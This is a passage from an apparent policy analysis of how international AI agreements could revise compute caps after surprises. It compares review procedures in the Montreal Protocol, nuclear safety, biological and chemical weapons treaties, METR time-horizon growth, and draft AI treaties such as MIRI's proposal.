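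If the true split were 5 and 3, the talks would be worth only 0.06, so greater uncertainty about the agreement makes planned renegotiation more valuable. Noise, meaning changes that have nothing to do with the agreement, makes it less valuable. If A's economy grows faster than B's under the cap, the cap may or may not be the cause. If the states can tell how the gains are divided only half the time, and otherwise leave the terms alone, the talks are worth about 0.33. If holding the talks lowers each state's payoff by 0.5, only the first of these three cases justifies them.

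Koremenos's main evidence is the NPT, which entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, with conferences every five years to review how it was working. Some governments had feared that it would obstruct European integration, but experience showed that it didn't. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, as the model predicts for states that have learned enough. This is a single case, though a well-chosen one. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, Koremenos found that about half of international security treaties have a limited duration, with an average of five years.

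The model fits AI less well in two respects. First, states in the model resolve their uncertainty once and can then settle on permanent terms, but what A and B learn about AI in their first year may be useless by their third. Second, the planned talks correct the division of gains on the assumption that bargaining power hasn't changed, but a breakthrough would change it a great deal.

A later model, in Koremenos's *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), is closer to the AI case. It treats a fixed term as insurance against shocks after signature, and Koremenos found support for it in a random sample of agreements. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reviewed eight studies of international institutions, and all five that examined the question found that flexibility increased with uncertainty about the state of the world. But it accepts a criticism that its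 theory assumes known outcomes with known probabilities, which AI negotiators don't have.

### How much can change between meetings

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how long a gap an AI agreement could tolerate. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it grows between two reviews by a factor of

2^(months between reviews ÷ 3.6).

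The last column of the table uses the doubling time of around seven months that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Time between reviews | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon | Growth at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10× | 3.3× |
| 3 years | 10 | about 1,000× | 35× |
| 5 years | 16.7 | about 100,000× | 380× |

Five years is the usual interval between review conferences of the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

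The larger numbers are not really forecasts. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A thousandfold increase would mean tasks of about 20 working years, and a hundred-thousandfold increase would mean about 2,000. Nobody can time a person on tasks that long, so the measure would stop working long before the trend reached them.

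A longer horizon also means less than it seems to. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish a task much faster than people do. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced member of the team less time. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

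Progress on messier work seems to be slower. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is too wide to ignore, although part of it may be an artifact, since Naam's conversion relies on a different capability index and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

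The trend could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already accelerating the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of the acceleration.

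Statistics alone won't settle the direction. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a 10 percent error either way would put three years' growth anywhere from about 550 to 2,200 times. The shape of the curve matters even more. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves that matched past data equally well. One put the arrival of a 125-year horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, and another between mid-2028 and early 2032.

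A and B don't need to resolve this to choose an interval. Even at the older rate, horizons would grow 35-fold in three years, so much of a review held every three years would concern models that no longer mattered.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes its own limits

The gap between meetings is only part of the delay, because the parties must then agree on new terms and those terms must take effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, handles this better than most treaties. Its parties meet every year and must assess the limits against new evidence at least every four years. They convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment.

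If the evidence supports a stricter limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, the parties can adopt an adjustment. A government must propose it six months before the meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

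When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The original terms required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that man-made chemicals were largely responsible for the hole, and that ozone was thinning over populated areas too. In June 1990, after the first assessment, the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In November 1992, after the second assessment, they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

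At the 1990 meeting, the parties adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day. The adjustment needed no ratification and took effect in March 1991, about eight months later. The amendment, which added several more chemicals, had to wait for ratifications and took effect in August 1992, after 25 months. Avoiding ratification therefore saved about 17 months. Yet three years had passed between the panel's findings and the first binding response, long enough for the time horizon to double ten times at the current rate.

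A and B could use the same division. They could change the number in the compute cap by adjustment, within a range agreed at signature, and use an amendment to replace the cap with something different, such as a loss limit. But with only two parties, B would have to agree to every change, so they would still have to bargain over each adjustment even though they wouldn't have to ratify it.

It could also meet resistance at home. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that a different kind of decision by the protocol's parties, about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not enforceable law in the United States, partly because of constitutional doubts about letting an international body make American law. A's legislature should probably approve the range and the procedure explicitly when it ratifies the treaty.

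The ozone parties also had an easier task because they all wanted to move in the same direction, a small number of companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available. Even so, their regular assessments could cover only what had been measured. Emissions of one banned CFC began rising after 2012, but scientists didn't report the rise until 2018. The parties discussed it within months because they were already due to meet that year.

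### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, provides for both scheduled and extraordinary meetings. Its parties are supposed to meet at least every three years to question one another about national reports on their nuclear plants. They can also hold an extraordinary meeting if a majority supports it. That meeting must take place within six months of a written request and proof of majority support.

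The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011, and a scheduled meeting happened to open in Vienna just 24 days later. But governments had written their reports months earlier, and nobody yet understood the accident well. The most useful thing the parties could do was arrange another meeting. They held it in August 2012, more than 17 months after the accident, and each government reported on what it had learned and changed.

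The extraordinary meeting revised the guidance for future reports and set up a working group to make the convention more effective, but it did not change any binding obligation. Switzerland wanted an amendment requiring that plants prevent the kind of long-term contamination seen in Japan, and that existing plants be improved to do so. The parties held a diplomatic conference on the proposal but could not agree, and in February 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration of principles instead.

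| Step | Time taken | Growth in time horizon over the same period, at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment, adoption to effect | 8 months | 5× |
| Fukushima to extraordinary meeting | 17 months | 29× |
| Ozone amendment, adoption to effect | 25 months | 130× |
| Fukushima to declaration | 47 months | 8,500× |

National governments moved much faster. Within days Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and the European Union started safety tests of its plants that June. The convention's slowness was tolerable because each state was responsible for its own reactors. A cannot make B's laboratories safe by itself, so a slow response would do A more harm.

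The review schedule later failed as well, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the parties to postpone their 2020 meeting. They eventually merged it with the next one in March 2023, leaving a gap of six years, twice the permitted maximum. An AI agreement should allow remote reviews and specify what happens if one is missed.

### Combining a calendar with events

Scheduled reviews and reviews called by events cover different failures. If B conceals an advance, A cannot invoke an event it doesn't know about, but a scheduled review can require B to report its largest training runs and answer questions about them. OpenAI published its loss data about nine months after the apparent break, and a quarterly duty to report would have brought the data out sooner. If the advance is obvious to everyone, waiting for the next scheduled review is pointless. Under a yearly review the average wait is six months,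 in which horizons would grow about 3.2-fold. If either state could call a meeting within 30 days, horizons would grow about 1.2-fold before it met.

One workable arrangement is for technical staff to compare data every quarter and for governments to review the cap every year, the interval California's law already uses for its definitions. Reopening the cap every quarter would go too far, because companies couldn't plan and each state would be tempted to withhold cooperation until the next round. Mitchell and Keilbach's study in *Rational Design* found that states prefer rigid rules when each side's benefits depend on the other carrying out the exact terms, as A's and B's do.

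Either state should be able to call an extra review without proof, perhaps once a year each. The technical staff should have the same power, so that not every call comes from an accuser. The limit on calls would discourage frivolous ones. Release from the cap should still need a separate finding by a panel.

Even if the parties meet quickly, they may not agree quickly, so they may want interim measures that lapse unless both confirm them. WHO's temporary recommendations similarly expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. For example, if a review found that B's new model had defeated the purpose of the cap, both states might have to halt training runs above half the cap for 90 days while they negotiated.

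Such measures should only tighten the terms, because a laboratory can resume a paused run but a temporary release can't be undone. B could abuse tightening too, by requesting a pause just as A was about to start an important run. Requiring the technical panel's approval, and barring a second pause based on the same facts, would limit the damage to about three months.

The lapse also rewards stalling by the state that dislikes the measure, but neither state would readily accept a pause on early evidence if it became permanent by default. Germany's reactor closures show the risk of haste. Parliament made them permanent in the summer of 2011, but courts later ruled that the original three-month order for one plant had been unlawful. A and B should therefore settle the legal basis for a pause when they sign, including who would compensate a company if the alarm proved false.

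## How do the biological and chemical weapons conventions review new science?

An agreement needs fewer triggers if its rules already cover things nobody has invented yet. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, do this by banning agents according to their intended purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion.

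The BWC bans microbes and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" unless their types and quantities have a peaceful or protective justification. A drug company may make tiny amounts of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms, but a state could not justify storing kilograms of it. The CWC applies a similar test to any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes. Chlorine is not on any of the CWC's lists, and waterworks use it every day, but an air force that drops it on a town is using a chemical weapon.

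CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the criterion keeps the ban relevant whatever scientists discover. In an experiment described in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues used a drug-design program to search for toxic molecules. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. It would be impractical to list all of them in a treaty, but making any of them as a weapon was already illegal.

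The criterion therefore covers most capability jumps in advance, but it does less about an efficiency gain or a rival's breakthrough. If gene synthesis becomes much cheaper, the ban stays the same, but the laboratory rules and export controls that enforce it may become too weak. Purpose is also hard to prove, because a fermenter can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and a defensive programme may need small amounts of the agent it defends against. Inspectors and customs officers can't work from purposes alone, so they need lists, which go out of date.

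### Five-yearly conferences and the consensus rule

Article XII of the BWC required a conference five years after the treaty took effect to review how it was working, taking new scientific and technological developments into account. The parties have since made these conferences regular, and held the ninth in 2022. At the conferences, they have repeatedly declared that the ban covers all new developments in the life sciences. This makes it hard for a government to argue that a new technique is exempt, but it doesn't establish which developments matter most or what to do about them. Many governments think a brief look every five years is too little, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

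The parties have also held annual meetings in most years since the early 2000s. The programme for 2018 to 2020 set aside two days a year for science (reproduced in a paper for the BWC Meeting of Experts, 2019), but some governments insist that only a review conference may take decisions. One delegate asked why states should trust themselves to be wise only once every five years, when the same people often attend both kinds of meeting.

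The parties have not discussed substantive issues at their annual meetings since 2022. Russia objects to the terms on which observers may take part, and without agreed rules of procedure the parties can only set dates and approve a short report. In December 2025 they opened and closed the meeting on the same day (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

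One state can obstruct the others this much because the parties decide by consensus. Several have done so. The United States ended negotiations on a verification protocol in 2001 by announcing that it would not accept the result. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that the talks could have continued without the consensus rule, as several delegations wanted at the time. Iran considerably weakened the outcomes of the 2016 and 2022 conferences. A consensus rule protects each state from obligations it never accepted, which is partly why 189 states have joined. But the BWC's parties also apply it to procedure, so one state can stop the others from even receiving advice.

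### The science body that does not exist yet

The 2022 conference decided to develop a mechanism to review relevant science and advise the parties. It asked a working group, open to all parties, to recommend how to set it up, and gave the group 60 days of meetings over four years. The group also had to cover six other subjects, including verification and help for poorer countries.

Governments started with two models for the science body. One was a small committee of selected experts, which could work quickly but would leave most countries out. The other was a forum open to experts from every party, which would be more inclusive but unwieldy. Most delegations eventually settled on a hybrid. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair has since revised, it had three parts:

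- a Review Group open to all parties, which would meet for four days a year
- a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, which would meet for six days a year
- temporary working groups on narrow technical questions

The whole mechanism would be purely advisory. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argued that it should be independent and scientifically grounded. The hybrid would only partly meet that standard. Committee members would serve as individuals, but governments would nominate them, and the drafters had not found a way to penalize experts who concealed a conflict of interest.

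A plan to create the body early, at a special conference in 2025, collapsed in December 2024 when Russia interpreted the group's mandate differently from the plan's supporters. The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025 and met again in February and August 2026. Three of the disputes within the group would probably come up in an AI agreement too.

One disagreement was about how often the experts should report. Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted the experts' reports to go to the conference held every five years. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the value of the advice, according to the United Nations transcript *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. The next day the delegates agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and that the conference would also get a five-year compilation.

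Another issue was who could start a temporary working group. If only a review conference could do so, a question that arose in the first year might have to wait four more. The February draft let the mechanism's chair propose a group in writing, and the group would go ahead unless a party objected. This would be quick if no one objected, but a state whose research was in question could do so. The draft also did not say who would pay for the group.

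The delegates also considered letting a temporary group hold an "emergency meeting", but dropped the phrase because they would have had to define an emergency. They agreed instead on 60 days' notice, which the group's members can shorten. A and B could avoid defining a trigger for their technical staff in the same way, so that experts could look at a development without anyone first having to prove that something extraordinary had happened.

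By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close the group was to success, because all agreement was provisional until the parties accepted the whole document, and the chair had set aside two contested questions, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meetings. The science body is also tied politically to a separate mechanism for cooperation and aid, because many developing countries want both or neither. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on science reporting but deep disagreement over export controls on biological materials, so a trade dispute could block the science body.

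Staff turnover made things worse. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations taught diplomats how scientific advice works. CBW Events estimated that, by February 2026, perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still attending.

The group's final session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. The parties' annual meeting, due from 14 to 16 December, was to choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference, expected in 2027. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". The group's chair warned that if the 2027 conference only starts a process, the parties may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to put the measures into practice. That would be ten years after they decided that they needed advice. He therefore wanted the 2027 conference to implement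 some decisions at once, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

### Meetings called by an accusation

The BWC does have a procedure that an event can trigger. Under Article V, the parties promise to consult one another about any problem with the treaty. Later review conferences gave every party the right to request a formal consultative meeting, which the others can't veto. States have used this right twice.

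In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, from a State Department plane that crossed the island in October 1996. The United States said the pilot had released smoke so that a nearby Cuban airliner could see the plane. The parties to the biological weapons convention met in Geneva in August 1997, about eight weeks after Cuba requested a meeting, and asked a small group of officials led by a British diplomat to investigate. In December the group reported that it could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

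Russia made the second request in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It claimed that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. The parties met in August and September and again failed to agree on a finding. Russia then became the first state to use Article VI, which lets a party take a complaint to the UN Security Council. On 2 November the Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. Russia and China voted for it, three members voted against and ten abstained.

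Both meetings took place quickly because the accuser didn't have to prove anything to get one. Many governments regarded Russia's claims as propaganda, but hearing them took only a few days in Geneva. That supports letting A or B call a review on its own judgment. The procedure failed at the next step because the BWC has no inspectors and no agreed way to gather evidence, so each government could keep its original view.

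Evidence about AI could disappear even faster than evidence about insects, because a laboratory can delete a model or its training logs in minutes. If A requests a review of a particular training run, B should have to preserve the records from the day of the request, and the technical staff should examine them before the governments meet.

### How the chemical convention changes its lists

Unlike the BWC, the CWC has its own inspectors and a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts, both part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. Governments nominate the experts, but the Director-General appoints them and receives their advice. The Board can't change the rules. It can work through temporary groups on specialised subjects, such as chemical forensics and biological toxins, and one on AI began work in 2025. The Director-General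 can set up such a group without 193 states agreeing on its subject, which probably explains why the CWC has had several while the BWC's parties were still arguing about how to create one. In August 2025, the BWC's chair used the Board as a model when he proposed reporting powers for the new science body, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

The CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with few or no uses except as weapons, such as sarin. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and must declare the facilities that make them. Governments use the schedules to determine what to declare, and inspectors use them to determine what to look for. The general purpose criterion, not the schedules, defines what is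 banned.

An ordinary amendment to the CWC needs a conference and ratifications, and a single negative vote defeats it. For a change to the schedules, the treaty provides a simpler procedure:

1. A party proposes the change, and the Director-General evaluates its consequences within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change, it counts as approved unless a party objects within another 90 days.
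4. If a party objects, the full Conference of the parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.
5. The change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval.

If no one objects, the CWC process takes about 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days. Silence counts as consent under both the CWC and the BWC draft. An objection would stop a proposal under the BWC draft, but under the CWC it only sends the proposal to a body that can outvote the objector.

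### Novichok, from Salisbury to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. It was a Novichok, one of a group of agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. OPCW laboratories confirmed in April that Britain had identified it correctly. The Skripals and a poisoned police officer survived, but a woman named Dawn Sturgess died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. At the time, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, did not include any Novichok.

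| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks | 226 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the change | 316 |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, which sends the proposal to the Conference | about 400 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts it by consensus, along with a revised Russian proposal | 633 |
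| 7 June 2020 | Both changes take effect | 826 |

Russia's proposal added another Novichok and a different class of nerve agents called carbamates. Of the 826 days, 226 passed before anybody made a proposal, the normal procedure took 360, and Russia's objection added the other 240. The objection had a benefit, since the final list was broader and Russia joined the consensus. The chemicals on that list were the first that states had ever added to the treaty's schedules.

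Novichoks were already publicly known by then. A Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the programme in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in a book in 2008. Leaked American cables show that in 2009 diplomats had instructions not to bring up the book. Some governments may have feared that a public listing would spread the formulas. In 2013 the Scientific Advisory Board mentioned the agents but said it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. A board of independent scientists can evaluate published research, but it is little use when the states that know most withhold what they know. Leading AI developers also withhold a lot of information.

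The delay did limited legal harm because making a Novichok as a weapon was illegal all along. Until June 2020, states had no specific duty to declare Novichoks or the facilities that made them, but nobody could claim that the gap in the list allowed an attack. An AI agreement with only a compute cap would have no such general ban in force while the parties updated the cap. If the update also took 826 days, METR's time horizon would grow more than 180-fold in that time at its recent rate.

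### When the purpose is the dispute

The CWC's other recent decision concerned a gap in the general purpose criterion. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In October 2002, militants held more than 800 people in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, before they stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs.

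Such drugs act on the central nervous system, and a dose that makes one person unconscious can kill another. Some governments argued that nobody could use them safely as an aerosol and that research into such use could become a cover for weapons work. Others said that the treaty allowed states to choose their own means of enforcing the law. They disagreed even though the Scientific Advisory Board had studied these chemicals and given its advice.

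On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted an understanding that aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions and Russia among those opposed, so the decision would have failed under a consensus rule. It came 19 years after the theatre siege and did not amend the treaty or list a new chemical.

When states settle an interpretation by vote, those that lose may not change their behaviour. With only two parties, A and B could not settle one by vote at all. They could name a neutral panel to interpret exceptions, preferably before either had a model that depended on the answer. An exception for "defensive" cyber research, for example, would almost certainly cause the same kind of argument, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

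### What depends on agents that states can list

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Source of scientific advice | No permanent body as of early December 2026 | A board of 25 experts and temporary groups |
| Who can start a study | The parties, by consensus | The Director-General |
| Who decides | The parties, by consensus, mostly every five years | The Executive Council and Conference, by vote if necessary |
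| Binding result | None beyond the original ban, though conferences record shared interpretations | A change to the schedules, 180 days after notice of approval |
| Measured delay | Almost four years of trying to create an advisory body, still unfinished | 27 months from Salisbury to listing, and 19 years from the theatre siege to a ruling |

Most of the difference in speed between the two conventions seems to come from who may act without everyone's permission. The chemical convention's five-yearly review conferences in 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document. Its parties could still list the Novichoks in between because the procedure for changing the schedules did not depend on a successful review conference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the BWC, which dates from the Cold War and has a tiny staff and budget. Living organisms are also harder to account for than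 chemicals because they reproduce and die.

The CWC's schedules work because a chemical stays the same. Sarin has the same structure and effects as it had in 1938, so a laboratory can compare a sample with a reference. Drafters can also list a whole family of related molecules by describing their shared structure. An AI model, however, can become more capable after its release when someone gives it better tools or more time to reason, and its developer would probably have replaced it by the time a committee had listed it by name. A and B should therefore list tests and thresholds instead of models. They could update the list using the CWC's procedure, with much shorter deadlines and a neutral panel to rule on objections.

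A ban by purpose also works better for chemical and biological agents than for AI. Nobody makes a tonne of nerve agent by accident or for ordinary commercial reasons. In the opening scenario, B's laboratory may have wanted only a cheaper model to sell, but that would not make A any safer. The purpose test could support a ban on building AI systems specifically to design weapons, but it could not replace a cap that exists because of what a model might do, whoever uses it.

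The BWC's words about "origin or method of production" may be more useful than its purpose test. A and B could agree that neither will train a model above a stated level of performance, whatever method or amount of compute it uses, and keep the compute cap as a simpler rule for inspectors to check. B would then have broken the agreement when its efficient model matched the old 10²⁷ models, and A could have objected without new terms. A would still have to prove how well the model performed. A laboratory can cross such a line by accident, so B's first duty should be to report and secure the model. If the agreement treated every accidental crossing as cheating, laboratories would have good reason not to test their models thoroughly.

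## How would the draft AI agreements handle a surprise?

Researchers have already drafted agreements to limit AI, so we can check how these would handle the surprises that worry A and B. The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

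### A technical body and two vetoes

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and does not regulate those below 10²². For runs in between, a laboratory must submit its code and data, use only training techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits are conservative because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

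A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would run the system from day to day and answer to an Executive Council. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the Council's members would be the United States and China, at first and perhaps permanently. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

| Article | What it allows | Timing |
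|---|---|---|
| III | The Director-General changes a FLOP limit, the size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research | At once, for 30 days |
| X | Inspectors enter a suspected site, if the Council agrees | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| XI | A state answers another state's concern | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| XIV | All parties review the agreement | Every 3 years |
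| XV | A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | 12 months' notice |

Under Article XIII, the technical body may also test any model from a declared training run to see whether the limits need changing. The draft sets no pass mark for these tests, and no result changes a limit automatically. The only condition for an emergency change is that "inaction poses a security risk", and the Director-General decides whether it does.

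An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve it, so either member can end it by not responding. An ordinary change to a technical definition appears to stand unless one of them vetoes it. Scher and colleagues chose three years between reviews because AI changes quickly, and they accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

### When to relax a limit

The draft would stay in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but it doesn't settle how to tell when that point has been reached. Finke addresses that question, assuming that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a similar compute cap and that no party can switch off another's chips.

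Finke looked for precedents in nine agreements, including the 1922 naval treaty, the NPT and the Paris Agreement. None names specific criteria for ending the agreement. They mostly cover how a state may leave before the parties have achieved their goal. The sample is small, though, and leaves out the 1936 naval treaty, which named an event that would raise its gun limit.

A condition for relaxing the cap should, in this analysis, meet four criteria:

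- **Accuracy:** it reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies are trying hard to satisfy it.
- **Verifiability:** the parties can tell when it has been met, from evidence they all trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** each state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks.
- **Precedent:** earlier agreements have used something similar with success.

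Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. For this ranking, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from AI.

| Candidate condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
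| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | – | High | – | Medium |

None of the candidates scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The high verifiability score for an absence of incidents also looks generous, since Finke concedes that the cause of an incident can be unclear and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage one.

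Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only candidate with high accuracy. But even a concrete measure of it could be misleading. In one private test of a model's safeguards, people spent a total of 3,000 hours without finding an approach that drew harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its cap after the private test would have done so too early.

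Finke recommends that states sign first and specify the conditions later, because nobody can yet write good ones. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

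Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke starts with the limits instead, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. The proposal's weakness is its fixed five-year term, since a state that wants no cap can reject every proposed condition and every extension, and companies that expect the cap to expire can spend those years preparing to scale up. One suggested variation would require agreement only from a smaller, named group of states, but the others would then lose their say.

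### Institutes and chips as gatekeepers

Other designs assign the power to change limits differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals, whose initial thresholds ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and one paper recommended revisions as often as every couple of months.

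The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let government AI safety institutes set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it, rather than specifying a number itself. Developers of models above the threshold would have to convince the institutes, at intervals during development, that the model posed no unacceptable risk. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states would have to pause the work. The process could be fast, because the institutes apparently wouldn't need a council's approval to lower the threshold. But the proposed provisions include no voting rule, so they don't settle what happens if A's and B's institutes disagree.

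*Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how the chip was used or block forbidden uses. Countries would still have to agree on which chips need the processor and continuously renegotiate that threshold. If a country with its own chip factories stopped agreeing, nothing would physically stop it from making chips without the processor.

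Software updates signed by all the approving states could change the rules on the chips. Each update might last three months, after which a chip without a new one would lock itself. If the states disagreed about an update, a majority of them could extend the old rules to keep the chips running. If A and B were the only approving states, though, both would have to agree to the extension.

These designs produce different results when A and B can't agree. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency limit lapses and the old one returns, so a state that prefers the old limit can stall. Under Finke's plan, stalling eventually removes the cap. If the chips lock themselves, the state that can more easily do without them has the advantage.

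### A tenfold efficiency gain

Suppose a laboratory in B accidentally discovers a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual compute. A run at the 10²⁴ cap could now achieve what used to take 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues worry about such sudden gains because there may be little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

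If A and B are the two Council members and everyone follows the draft, the response would go like this:

1. The laboratory reports its discovery to a national agency, which shares the report with the technical body.
2. The technical body keeps the method off its approved list, and inspectors refuse any run above 10²² FLOP that uses it.
3. The Director-General lowers the cap to 10²³ the same day, and may also lower the threshold for monitoring and the limit on unmonitored clusters.
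4. Within thirty days A and B both approve the new limits, or the old ones return.

The approved list is probably the strongest of these protections. B can veto the lower cap after thirty days, but it can't add the method to the list on its own.

Small clusters are harder to deal with. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, without monitoring. The drafters estimate that such a cluster could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, so it could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. With the new method, a run of that size would match a model that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would be illegal, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. The Director-General could lower the limit on cluster size, but an emergency change lasts only thirty days, while the draft gives states 120 days to find and consolidate their chips.

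The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General may issue a second thirty-day order when the first lapses, or what happens to training runs already under way. B could probably use the Council members' general veto to cancel the order on its first day.

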